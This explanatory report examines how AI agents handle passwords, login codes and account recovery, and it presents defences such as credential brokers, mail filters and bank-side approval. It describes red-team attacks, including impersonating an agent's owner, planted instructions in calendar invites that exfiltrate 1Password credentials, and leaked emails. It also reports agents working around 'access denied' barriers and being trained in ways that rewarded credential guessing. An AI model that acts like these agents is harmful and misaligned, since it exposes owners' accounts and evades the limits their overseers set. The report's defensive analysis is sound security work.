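In another scenario, the user asks the agent to forward meeting notes to a coworker who joined late, and the notes happen to contain database passwords. Every model failed on every run before the testers added the advice. Even with the advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all three runs and GPT-4.1 Mini failed one. An agent that forwards a long email thread could leak a login code in the same way, without anyone asking for it.

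The improvement may be smaller outside the benchmark. 1Password wrote both the scenarios and the advice, and although the advice mentions no scenario, its rules about reading addresses and checking content before sharing it closely fit these two traps. Meller gives no figure for how often the models refused harmless requests after reading the advice. The benchmark doesn't cover real browsers, groups of agents or attacks that develop over a long conversation, and only a few scenarios involve prompt injection. It tested models available in February 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced several of them.

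### Strangers who pass for the owner

An agent also has to know who is asking. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents with file storage and accounts on the chat service Discord, and had them use email. Four ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break them.

One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris". In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID was still the researcher's, and refused again. But in a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation, it took the researcher for Chris. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files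 that held its memory and configuration, and the researcher was able to reassign administrative access.

In both channels, Ash seems to have followed the rule of obeying its owner. In the second channel, it identified the owner mainly by name and tone. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also takes requests by email and text message needs a reliable way to recognize its owner on each.

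Other agents protected a secret only when someone asked for it specifically. Jarvis refused to give a stranger the Social Security number contained in an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. Ash gave another stranger a list of 124 emails with their senders and subject lines, followed by the text of nine. If one of those subject lines had contained a login code, the list could have been enough to take over an account.

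De Boer reports in *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* that the mathematician Hannah Fry called her own OpenClaw agent from another number and posed as a man named George. The agent gave her passwords and other login secrets, though it had explicit instructions never to share them.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures and did not try to measure how common they are. Their agents had few restrictions, and the software was at an early stage. Some attempts to manipulate the agents failed, and in one case an agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like social engineering.

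### The developers' own figures

Commercial agents do much better against planted text, at least in tests that their developers report. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, includes a task in which an email agent reads a planted instruction to forward a security code to a stranger.

In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments, each containing an attack that the model was certain to encounter. With the usual safeguards off and ten attempts allowed in each environment, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded. None succeeded in "auto mode", which checks incoming text for planted instructions and blocks actions that look dangerous.

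A test with no successes doesn't rule out a low success rate. If n independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 5%. For 1,100 attempts, that limit is about 0.3%. But ten attempts in the same environment are not really independent, and counting each of the 110 environments as one attempt raises the limit to about 2.7%.

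The testers also developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Attackers do better when they can practice on the exact scenarios. In a separate test on coding tasks, an automated attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, even with the checks for planted instructions on. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions because a real attacker rarely knows the target setup or gets 200 tries at it. Anthropic announced the next version in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

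OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of how dots handle malicious email. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails got a dot to disclose private information, forward mail, divert a payment or take any other unauthorized action that the test scored. In a second test, an automated attacker kept rewriting an email based on the dot's responses, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

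The attacker in both tests was a version of GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist such attacks. Dots may therefore resist GPT-Red better than they resist unfamiliar attackers. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation, and OpenAI tightened its policies in response. OpenAI says that some vulnerabilities remain, but that they are hard to reproduce and need a lot of preparation.

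The security company Gray Swan tested the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, with attacks from public competitions. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1's figure on the same company's benchmark was 1.0%, but the two developers' reports cover slightly different sets of attacks. These figures combine many kinds of harm, so they don't measure how an agent handles login codes specifically.

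### What the developers' rules cover

Developers also publish rules about when an agent must stop and involve its owner.

| Agent | Passwords | Other steps that involve the owner |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dots and cloud browser | Owner approves the use of a saved login and takes over to change a password | Certain messages, purchases, money transfers and, by default, visits to new sites |
| Claude in Chrome | Owner approves each login filled by 1Password | Actions that Claude's own safety review singles out |
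| Chrome's built-in agent, as Google described it in December 2025 | Owner approves the use of a saved password, which the model doesn't see | Visits to sensitive sites such as banks, purchases and messages |
| Meta's Muse | Can use a password the owner supplies | Sending an email or completing a purchase |

The four companies agree that spending money needs the owner's attention, and all but Meta describe an approval step for saved passwords. They differ more on steps that change what an agent or application can access. For example, Muse can set up some connections by itself, while OpenAI makes the owner take over for a password change.

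Rules like these reduce mistakes, especially for models that make more of them. OpenAI tested its models with and without its confirmation policy on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With the policy, the share of tasks with an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's rate started lower and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate of leaking data barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

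The rules apply mainly when an agent takes an action, such as sending a message. An agent usually needs no approval to read connected mail, which may already contain a code, so rules for codes have to cover what the agent does with a secret it has already seen.

### Four questions before using a secret

The following procedure is a synthesis of these tests and rules, and no single company's policy. Before an agent uses a password, code or link, or approves a request for access, it should ask four questions:

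1. Did the owner start this flow? The evidence must be the owner's own request, or the agent's record of a login it has just begun for her. An email that opens with "You asked to reset your password" proves nothing, since a stranger may have requested it.
2. Do the service, time and purpose match? If the agent is logging in to the photo shop, the code should come from the photo shop, arrive within a minute or two and be for logging in. A code for changing a phone number fails this test, even if it comes from the right shop at the right moment.
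3. Where will the secret go? A code or password belongs only on the site of the service that issued it or holds the account. The agent should check the full address before it opens the page, and again before it types anything.
4. Does the step change who controls the account? New passwords, new recovery details and new OAuth grants all do this, or can do it.

If the answer to any of the first three questions is wrong or unclear, the agent doesn't use the secret. If the answer to the fourth is yes, the owner completes the step herself, regardless of the other answers.

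The questions catch different mistakes. On the fake Microsoft page, Claude Opus 4.6 would have passed the first question because the user had asked it to open the document, but the third would have stopped it. Ash got the first question wrong because it mistook a stranger's request for its owner's.

### Five cases

| What happens | What decides the case | Default |
|---|---|---|
| A reset email arrives that nobody requested | The owner didn't start it | Ignore it and report it |
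| A code arrives for a login the owner asked for | All four answers are satisfactory | Use it once, on the matching site |
| An email asks for a code | The code would leave the site it belongs to | Refuse |
| An OAuth consent screen appears | It gives an application lasting access | Hand it to the owner |
| Someone asks for a new recovery address | It changes who can restore the account | Hand it to the owner |

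#### A reset email that nobody requested

The agent doesn't open any link in the email, including one labeled "This wasn't me", which could be fake. It tells Ines which service the email claims to come from and when it arrived, so she can go to the site herself. Its message shouldn't include the code or link, since that would leave a working secret in her chat history. During a flood like the one at X, one message with a count is more useful than forty alerts.

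#### A code for a login the owner asked for

Ines tells the agent to order prints. The shop accepts her password and emails her a code. The agent finds the newest message from the shop, checks that the code is for logging in, and enters it in the tab where it started the login. It doesn't repeat the code in the chat.

If the shop rejects the code, the agent shouldn't try older ones from the mailbox. It can request one replacement and then ask Ines for help. It should also stop if two codes arrive at once, because someone else may be trying to get in and the agent could approve their attempt.

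By asking the agent to log in for her, Ines has accepted that the code no longer shows she is present, but the shop may not have agreed to this.

#### An email asking for a code

The agent refuses to email the code, however official the request looks. A service that has sent Ines a code needs her to enter it on its own page, not email it back. The sender may also claim to be Ines, writing from a new address because she is locked out. The agent can't verify this, and the real Ines can get the code from her own mailbox or phone. By default, the agent also refuses requests made by chat or phone.

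#### An OAuth consent screen

Some tasks require giving an application new access to the user's account. The agent can open the consent screen and explain which application is requesting access, what the scopes allow and why the task needs them. The user then presses "Allow" or closes the page. If the screen appeared while the agent was doing something unrelated, such as reading a recipe, the agent should tell the user, because that is a strong reason to refuse.

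#### A request to change the recovery address

If a message in Ines's usual chat asks the agent to replace the recovery address for her bank, she may have written it herself, or someone may have taken over her chat account, as in Okta's Telegram test. The agent can find the settings page and leave the change to her. Few people change a recovery address more than once in several years, so this takes her very little time.

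### Is this too strict?

An agent that refused everything to do with passwords and codes would be useless for much of what people want from it. It could read a public timetable but not change Ines's train ticket. Users would also work around the refusals, most obviously by pasting a password or code into the chat, where it may stay in the history. Okta saw an agent encourage this by asking for an X password in a Telegram chat, which isn't end-to-end encrypted.

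This is a good argument against refusing by default, and it's why the procedure allows the second case. An agent that shops and books travel will encounter login codes far more often than consent screens or changes to recovery details. If it handles routine logins itself and stops only for lasting changes, it remains almost as useful to Ines. She is also more likely to read approval requests if they don't appear every few minutes.

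A better objection to making the owner handle every password change is that many people keep using a leaked password because changing it is a nuisance. In May 2025, Google announced a Chrome feature for this problem. When Chrome detects a compromised password during login, it can offer to change it. If the user agrees, Chrome generates a strong new password, enters it in the site's form and saves it in Google's password manager. The feature works only on supported websites.

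Changing the password replaces the credential that opens the account, so under the fourth question Ines would normally do this step herself. But she has just logged in, and she approves the specific change in Chrome's own interface, not in reply to an email. Chrome chooses the new password, so a stranger can't supply one, and it goes to the site and to a password manager she already uses. A developer could reasonably make an exception for a tool this narrow, while still requiring a general-purpose agent to leave password changes to the user. Even then, if the site accepts the new password and Chrome fails to save it, Ines may need the recovery channel to get back in.

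### Why good behavior by the model is not enough

A model trained to follow the four questions nearly every time can still fail too often to protect a mailbox that can be used to get into other accounts, because attackers can send many emails cheaply. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack works on one agent in a thousand. Sending it to 100,000 mailboxes with agents would produce about 100 successes. If a single owner's agent reads 200 such emails in a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

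According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

Agents also tend to look for a way around whatever blocks them. OpenAI tested its models with barriers such as an "access denied" message. GPT-6 Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19% of runs, mostly in low-stakes situations and without the product's safeguards, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent blocked by a login page might likewise try to get in using a reset link from the user's mailbox.

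Training can accidentally encourage agents to guess credentials. Anthropic found that some computer tasks it used to train Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, had rewarded such guessing. The model then showed related behavior in tasks it hadn't trained on. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from future training runs. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it can't verify more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, the same weakness that let a stranger pass as "Chris".

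Long-running agents can lose track of which permission belongs to which task. When OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks, it flagged moderate scope violations in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of samples with ten. Typical violations were minor, such as carrying information from one task into another, but remembering a code from one login during the next would be more serious. Dots stopped correctly in all 17 cases where someone explicitly changed their permissions.

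Some attacks don't depend on the model's judgment about codes. In Zenity's takeovers through Claude in Chrome, code running in the victim's browser read the mailbox directly.

As with support assistants, the remedy is to enforce limits outside the model. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher interviewed in 1P_nick's *How prompt injection attacks work* (2026), also recommends this. Ordinary software can enforce much of the procedure. It can record the logins the agent has started and withhold any code that doesn't match one, refuse to fill in a password at the wrong address, and block the agent from consent screens and recovery settings. It can also keep the password from the model altogether, as 1Password does for Claude.

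These controls depend much less on the model behaving well, though they still need its judgment in unusual cases that fixed rules don't cover. Careful behavior reduces how often an agent tries something harmful, and the controls limit the damage when it does. Keeping passwords from the agent is the simplest and most effective way to protect them because, as Kirk and Daly point out, an agent can't expose a secret it never received.

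## Letting an agent log in without seeing the password

A credential broker can enter Ines's password at the photo shop so that her agent doesn't have to. The broker is a component that stores secrets and uses them for an agent without showing them to the model. The agent can't copy the password or try it on other sites, but once logged in, it can still look through her account.

### One login through a broker

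1Password's link to Claude is a broker of this kind, launched in July 2026. Suppose Ines asks Claude to order forty prints and has saved her shop password in 1Password. As 1Password describes the process, the login then takes six steps:

1. Claude reaches the shop's login page and tells 1Password which site it wants to sign in to, perhaps with a short reason.
2. 1Password checks that the request comes from a registered Claude session and looks for matching logins. On a business account, an administrator must also have allowed agents to use autofill.
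3. The 1Password desktop app shows Ines which login Claude wants. She approves it with her fingerprint, picks another or refuses.
4. Claude stops reading the page. 1Password's browser extension compares the page's address with the one saved with the login and fills in the password only if they match. If the shop wants a code from a generator set up in 1Password, the extension fills that in too.
5. The extension submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it didn't, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks again.
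6. Claude learns that the login succeeded and carries on in a logged-in session.

At step 2, 1Password uses the agent's request only to find matching logins, because planted text may have influenced the request. Claude sees the title, username and saved websites of each login Ines approves, but not the password. The extension keeps an encrypted copy of the approved login in memory until the task ends, for at most nine hours. Deleting that copy doesn't log Claude out of the shop, whose session cookie may last much longer.

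The address check at step 4 would have stopped the models that typed a password into a fake Microsoft page in 1Password's benchmark, because it compares addresses and ignores how the page looks. The match doesn't have to be exact. By default, a login saved for one part of a site also works on its other subdomains. If the right login doesn't appear, 1Password advises Ines to update the saved address and try again. On a look-alike page, that would be a serious mistake because it would defeat the check.

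### What a planted instruction can still do

Suppose a customer review on the shop's site contains planted text, and Claude follows it after logging in. The text can't make Claude reveal the password, so the attacker can't try it on Ines's other accounts. But it could still lead Claude to:

- order four hundred prints, or send the forty to a stranger, if the shop has her card on file;
- copy her photographs, home address and past orders to another site;
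- replace the email address on the account, if the shop doesn't ask for the password again, so that later reset links go to the attacker;
- ask 1Password for a second login, with a plausible reason that Ines might accept.

Ines can block the last of these by refusing the prompt. Blocking the others depends on the shop's rules and Claude's own safeguards, because 1Password's protection ends once Claude is logged in.

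The damage also depends on what the account contains. If Ines approves a login to her mail account, Claude never sees the mail password but can read every reset link in the mailbox, so even a broker that works perfectly gives her little protection there.

### The PleaseFix findings

A misled agent is even more dangerous when it is logged in to a password manager's own website. In March 2026, Zenity (2026) announced PleaseFix, a group of weaknesses in AI browsers. One involved Perplexity's Comet and the ordinary 1Password extension, months before the link to Claude existed.

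Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a user who asks Comet to deal with a calendar invitation containing text planted by an attacker. The text leads the agent to 1Password's website, where the unlocked extension signs it in automatically. The agent opens a saved login, reads the password and sends it to the attacker. In a second version, the agent changes the password of the 1Password account and sends the attacker the details needed to take the account over. A second factor would have kept the attacker out of the account but would not have stopped the agent from sending individual passwords.

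The researchers didn't break 1Password's encryption or fool its address check. Comet just used the website as its owner could have done.

Zenity reported the attack to both companies on November 3, 2025. 1Password decided that month that its own product had no vulnerability. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, attribute the risk to AI browsing in general. They point out that the extension fills logins only on matching sites, can't export a whole vault at once and can't be used while locked. The site-matching limit did not help here because the agent read the password on 1Password's own site. 1Password still added a setting that turns off the automatic sign-in.

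Zenity says Perplexity acknowledged the weakness and had introduced three measures by February 13, 2026. Perplexity improved its detection of planted text, made Comet stricter about asking users before sensitive actions, and let users block the agent from sites they choose. Zenity considers the last measure the strongest because the block applies regardless of what the agent has read.

Zenity announced that Perplexity had fixed the underlying problem before publication, but according to the technical account, users had to set up the site block themselves, and 1Password's automatic sign-in stayed on by default. In the setup that Zenity tested, the extension could remain unlocked for eight hours. Another PleaseFix attack made Comet read files on the user's computer, and Zenity got past Perplexity's first fix for it twice.

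1Password has since introduced Agentic Mode, which hides the extension's menus and suggestions while an agent controls a browser tab. The agent can then use only the logins approved for its task. At launch, Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* reported that the mode would work only with Claude at first. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) says it also supports other agents but doesn't name them. Comet users would therefore do better to turn off the automatic sign-in than to rely on Agentic Mode.

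### Other ways to hide the secret

OpenAI's cloud browser can have Ines enter her password herself. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates this feature to August 25, 2026. When the agent reaches a login page, it pauses and shows her a form. Before the form appears, a second model checks for signs of phishing, and Ines can inspect the address and the live page. What she types goes straight to the remote browser, and OpenAI says the model can't see her username or password.

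An earlier OpenAI product, since discontinued, gave users control of the whole browser to log in. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, users took over at the login page, and the system captured no screenshots while they typed. The cloud browser still lets users take over when the agent gets stuck.

Copes's *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* compares further options for developers who build their own agents. Bitwarden, another password manager, published an early test version of its Agent Access SDK in March 2026. The owner approves each request, and Bitwarden then passes the password to the program that runs the agent. With Browser Use, an open-source library, the model writes only a placeholder such as "shop password". The library replaces the placeholder with the real password when it types into the page, and the developer can restrict each password to one site.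 The developer also has to turn off screenshots, since one might show the model a filled-in password.

For services that offer OAuth, a token vault stores the user's tokens and adds them to the agent's requests. If a user asks for tomorrow's appointments, the model writes the request and the vault attaches the token for the user's calendar. Arcade, Nango and Auth0 sell these vaults.

| Design | What the agent can use | Main weakness |
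|---|---|---|
| Password manager fills the form (1Password for Claude) | A logged-in session | The session allows almost everything the owner can do |
| Owner fills the form (OpenAI's cloud browser) | A logged-in session, kept for later tasks | The phishing check relies on a model and on the owner's attention |
| Password manager gives the password to a program (Bitwarden) | Whatever the program lets it use | A careless program could show the model the password |
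| Library replaces a placeholder (Browser Use) | A logged-in session | The developer's script holds the password in readable form |
| Token vault | Actions within the grant's scope | It works only with services that offer OAuth |

Where a token vault is available, it is usually the best choice for Ines, because it can limit what the agent does as well as hide the secret. The other designs protect her password but let the agent do anything she can do on the site. The cloud browser's session also stays on OpenAI's machines after she closes her laptop. To end it, she has to clear that site's data in the cloud browser's settings.

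### Cards that work once

1Password's integration with Claude doesn't fill in credit cards, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*. For card payments, Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a version of Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, that gives an agent a new card for each purchase.

Ines first connects the agent to her wallet through an OAuth grant. To buy something, the agent sends Link a request that explains the purchase. Once Ines approves it, Link returns a one-time-use card or a Shared Payment Token, an equivalent for payments between software systems. Link can limit either one to a particular amount, currency and merchant. The agent never receives the details of her real card.

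Unlike a broker, Link gives the agent a secret, but a thief could do little with it. If Ines approves $30 for the photo shop, someone who copies the card number can't spend $500 with it or use it at another shop. Like the card number, a one-time code works only once, but it can give a thief access to a whole account.

The limits don't control what the agent buys or where the shop sends it, so planted text could still get the agent to spend the $30 on prints for a stranger. For now, Ines has to approve every request, but Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may pay without asking.

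### Filtering codes and reset mail

A broker protects secrets that Ines has already saved, but reset links and emailed codes arrive later, in a mailbox that her agent may be able to read without going through the broker. OpenAI used a stolen reset code as its example when it explained prompt injection to users of ChatGPT agent.

One remedy is to put a filter between the mailbox and the agent. AgentCloak, a small project by the developer ryanfren, holds the mailbox's credentials and gives the agent only the messages that pass its checks. By default, it blocks password resets, login codes and login alerts, which it recognizes from 34 patterns in subject lines. It also blocks mail from 13 types of sensitive sender. It withholds the whole message, so a code in the subject line stays hidden too. The agent can't change these settings.

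Large mail providers don't appear to offer anything this specific. Fastmail lets its customers choose whether an agent may read, write or send mail, but none of these levels excludes login codes. An agent that uses Google's Gmail connector has the same permissions as the user.

Microsoft has a much blunter tool that lets administrators stop Copilot from using any mail from outside the organization. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains that the service compares the sender's domain with a list of the organization's own, and that the policy covers old messages as well as new ones. Employees can still read the mail because Microsoft leaves the stored messages unchanged. The policy would hide the photo shop's reset emails from Copilot, but also every question from a customer.

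Some agent developers filter mail for other reasons. flespi's *Email AI agent connector* ignores messages from no-reply addresses, which many services use to send codes. The agent therefore doesn't react when a code arrives from one of these addresses, but it can still read other folders on request.

#### What Android does with notifications

Android provides a precedent for filtering codes centrally. Since Android 15, released in 2024, the system has hidden one-time codes from most apps that read notifications, with exceptions for a few kinds of app, such as those that pass notifications on to a watch. The phone's owner still sees the code, and the protection doesn't depend on the app's developer.

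A mail provider could treat connectors the same way. It would show Ines the full message in its own app and hide any code or reset link from applications that use an OAuth grant. Li and colleagues proposed something similar in 2018, a second check before anyone could open recovery mail.

The Android feature covers only notifications. An agent that can open the messages app and look at the screen will still find the code there.

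#### When the filter is wrong

In a made-up example, Ines receives 3,000 emails a year, and 100 of them contain a code or reset link. A filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would hide 99 dangerous emails and 29 harmless ones from her agent. The agent might then miss a flight change because the filter blocked an airline email asking Ines to "verify" her booking.

The total understates the risk from the one dangerous message that gets through, because a service usually sends the same reset email every time, changing only the link. If the filter misses the photo shop's reset email once, it will probably miss it every time, and an attacker can request another whenever he likes.

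Choosing what the agent may see is safer. AgentCloak can restrict an agent to certain folders, so Ines could set a rule in her mail program that moves airline messages to a travel folder, and share only that folder. If the rule misses a message, the agent can't see it. The airline's login codes might still end up in the folder, so she would need the filter there as well.

Even when filtering works, it stops the agent from finishing a login that requires an emailed code and from warning Ines about a reset she didn't request. AgentCloak can report to the agent how many messages it has withheld, but the count doesn't show which account someone may be trying to enter. A better filter would send the reset warning directly to Ines. It could also release a single code when the broker detects that a login has just begun, if the filter and broker work together.

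### Separate mailboxes

Ines can avoid much of this filtering by giving the agent its own email address. She forwards only the messages it needs and does not connect it to her everyday mailbox. If she forwarded everything automatically, the agent would also receive the reset links.

The agent can also use its address to open accounts for itself. Nylas, which sells email tools to developers, shows how software can pick out the codes for these accounts by checking that the sender's domain belongs to the right service and that the subject line looks like that of a code email. Barraclough, writing on another Nylas site, calls the inbox "a credential store". The term describes the risk as well as the use, because anyone who misleads the agent may get into every account registered to its address. The address is therefore suitable for a parking app or a price-alert service, but not for Ines's bank.

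Strangers can still send planted text to the agent's mailbox. They will find fewer secrets there than in hers.

Ines should keep her recovery mailbox out of every agent's reach, so she shouldn't forward its mail to an address that an agent can read. A broker creates another way in, because if she has saved the mailbox's password in 1Password, her agent could ask to use it and she might approve out of habit. She can avoid this by allowing only passkey logins to that mailbox, since 1Password for Claude can't fill in passkeys.

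According to Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026), the ChatGPT setting that turns off recovery by email also sends alerts about new logins and lets users end active sessions, which would help if someone had stolen a cookie.

### What a broker costs

A broker keeps many secrets in one place, so a flaw in it can expose all of them. Anyone who uses a password manager already faces some of this risk, so a broker adds little. 1Password had to fix a flaw in how its extension signs in to 1Password.com, and afterwards allowed fewer of its own web addresses to take part in unlocking. The company also accepts that malicious software running on Ines's Mac could interfere with the link to Claude.

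Token vaults store many people's secrets together, so an intruder who broke into one might get tokens for hundreds of customers, as happened with Drift. Developers could reduce the damage by tying each token to a key that the intruder can't copy.

Many sites offer a broker no better option than a password. Copes points out that airlines and banks generally don't offer OAuth for personal accounts, so an agent there gets a full session even if it only needs to check a booking. He considers this reasonable for an airline account, provided the agent stops before it spends money. He would keep agents away from his bank, partly because most banks' terms forbid automated access.

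Ines also has to be available to approve each request Claude makes, so Claude can't start a new login while she sleeps. She has to log in herself on sites that accept only passkeys, and 1Password warns that "Sign in with Google" may not work as intended.

Leaving the agent logged in everywhere would avoid these interruptions, but planted text could then cause it to misuse any of those sessions. Copes recommends starting with a separate browser profile that is signed in to nothing and making the broker the only way into any account. Ines would then have to log out of the photo shop after the order, or this profile would accumulate open sessions too.

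## Getting approval from the account owner

1Password asks Ines to approve each login, and Link asks her to approve each purchase. Both are examples of step-up approval, an extra confirmation by the account owner, required before a sensitive action. Her approval is only meaningful if she gave it herself and knew what she was approving, so it has to meet three requirements:

- The request reaches her through a channel that the agent can't read or answer.
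- It states the exact action.
- Her answer works once, for that action only.

All three have precedents in older rules for logins and payments.

### Where the requirements come from

The first requirement comes from NIST's rules for out-of-band authentication, in which a service contacts the user's device through a second channel. Temoshok and colleagues specify that the user must possess and control the device, and that the channel must support private communication. Part of the third requirement comes from their rule that a code works only once. They also treat a change of phone number as adding a new authenticator, with its own checks. Without those checks, an agent could replace the number and receive the next request itself.

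But this kind of code confirms a login and isn't tied to a particular action. If Ines's bank sent her only a six-digit code, she might think she was paying the photo shop €30 when a misled agent had entered €3,000 and a stranger's account.

European payment law has a rule against this, called dynamic linking, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). Its chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* requires the payment provider to show the payer the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and the provider may accept it only if neither has changed. A code for €30 to the photo shop is therefore useless for any other payment. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, so a one-time code or a digital signature can meet the rule.

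If the final price isn't known, the approval must be specific to the maximum amount the payer has agreed to. For a batch of payments, it must be specific to the total and to each payee. According to a question published by the European Banking Authority (EBA), one batch might contain thousands of account numbers. Software can tie a code to all of them, but nobody can check thousands of payees on a phone. An agent that asks Ines to approve "all outstanding invoices" creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

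The Council of the EU adopted a new Payment Services Regulation on October 29, 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). In *Impact of PSD3* (2026), Clifford Chance expected most of the regulation to apply 21 months after it enters into force, in the first half of 2028. Clifford Chance had assumed adoption in the spring, so the second half of 2028 now looks like the earliest date.

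Dynamic linking covers only payments. A service could use the same design for other steps, for example by tying Ines's approval to one account and one new recovery address.

### Circle's emailed codes

Circle's *Agent wallets* describes a digital wallet that an agent can operate without receiving the wallet's keys. The agent pays in USDC, a digital currency designed to be worth one US dollar. The owner can limit spending per transaction, day, week and month (the default limit is 100 USDC a month) and restrict which addresses receive money. Circle rejects requests that break these rules, even if someone has misled the agent.

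To change a limit, the owner has to enter a single-use code that Circle sends by email. *I-HITL*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, reports that such codes are not reliable evidence of a person's approval when an agent can read the owner's email. Circle added its warning about agents with unrestricted email access after the researchers shared their findings.

Ines could follow this advice by registering the wallet with her separate recovery mailbox. Even then, the email should state the old and new limits. Otherwise she might think she was raising the limit from 100 to 150 USDC when the agent had requested 15,000.

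Some approvals also last longer than they seem to. A wallet owner can allow another party to withdraw up to a set amount later. Circle counts the full amount against the limits when the agent submits this permission, but lowering the limits later doesn't cancel it, and the other party can still use it outside Circle. A request for such a permission should therefore look different from a request for a single payment.

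### One payment, approved on a phone

A bank can avoid sending codes that an agent could read by asking for approval in its own app. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard way to do this, known as CIBA. An application contacts the bank directly, and the customer answers on her phone. An agent in her browser has no consent page to click, because the request never passes through the browser. In one of the standard's examples, a bank teller starts a request that the customer approves on her own device, and an agent can start a request in the same way.

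On its own, CIBA carries only a short message about the action. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, provide the missing detail. Their standard, also called RFC 9396, lets an application request permission for a specific payment instead of a broad scope such as "make payments". One of their examples is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A". If Ines's agent wanted to make that payment, the two standards could work together like this:

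1. The agent's application sends the bank a request that identifies Ines and gives the amount, the payee and the payee's account number. It adds a short reference, such as "K7M2", and shows her the same reference in the chat.
2. The bank checks which application is asking and refuses any payment details it doesn't recognize. If everything is in order, it returns an identifier for the request, which might expire after two minutes.
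3. The bank's app shows Ines the name of the application, the amount, the payee and the reference. She chooses which of her accounts to pay from.
4. She approves with a passkey or refuses.
5. If she approves, the application exchanges the identifier for an access token that is limited to this payment. The identifier then stops working.
6. The application sends the payment order with the token. The bank compares the two and pays only if they match.

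This process can involve three signatures, and each covers something different:

| What is signed | Who signs it | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The agent's application | Amount, payee, reference and expiry time |
| The passkey response | Ines's phone | A fresh challenge from the bank |
| The access token | The bank | Amount, payee and the account Ines chose |

CIBA makes the first signature optional. Banks should still require it for payments, because it gives them evidence of what the application requested.

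The bank must refuse a second payment with the same token. Using the identifier only once isn't enough to prevent one, because the token may last longer than the identifier. An example token in RFC 9396 lasts an hour. The bank should also not issue a refresh token for a single payment, although CIBA allows one.

An agent misled by planted text may describe a payment to a stranger as "holiday prints". The bank should therefore take the amount and payee shown on the phone from the payment details it will enforce, and label any explanation as coming from the application. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity service, requires a readable statement of purpose in its version of CIBA. This statement is useful to Ines, but she should rely on it less than on the payee's name.

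An agent may not know in advance how much detail a bank needs. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard reply for services to send when a request contains too little detail. The application could then supply the missing details and ask Ines to approve them.

### What a passkey adds

A passkey that needs a fingerprint or PIN makes step 4 much harder to fake, but the phone's prompt usually names the website and the account, not the amount or the payee. Suppose Ines expects to log in to her bank while a misled agent is starting a €1,000 payment. The prompt could look the same for the login and the payment, so the bank has to show her the payment on a screen that the agent doesn't control.

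The bank can also calculate the challenge from the payment details, so that the signature covers them. Helsinki Fintech includes a vendor's description of a similar design, in which the banking app shows the payment, the customer uses a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone calculates a code from the payment data. If anyone changes the amount afterwards, the code no longer matches. This protects Ines only if the app showed her the correct payment. An agent that controls her phone might interfere with the display, so the safest device for approvals is one that the agent can't operate.

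### Signed mandates for purchases

Ines can't answer a request that expires in two minutes while she is asleep. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, points out that today's payment systems are designed for a person to be present at checkout. They offer little support for delegating authority to software or proving what the user intended.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorized. Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agentic payments June 2026* (2026) describes two kinds. A Checkout Mandate states what the user wants to buy and under what conditions. A Payment Mandate covers the amount, payment method and timing. In May 2026, the FIDO Alliance announced that it had received AP2 as a contribution, along with Verifiable Intent, a related system that Mastercard developed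 with Google.

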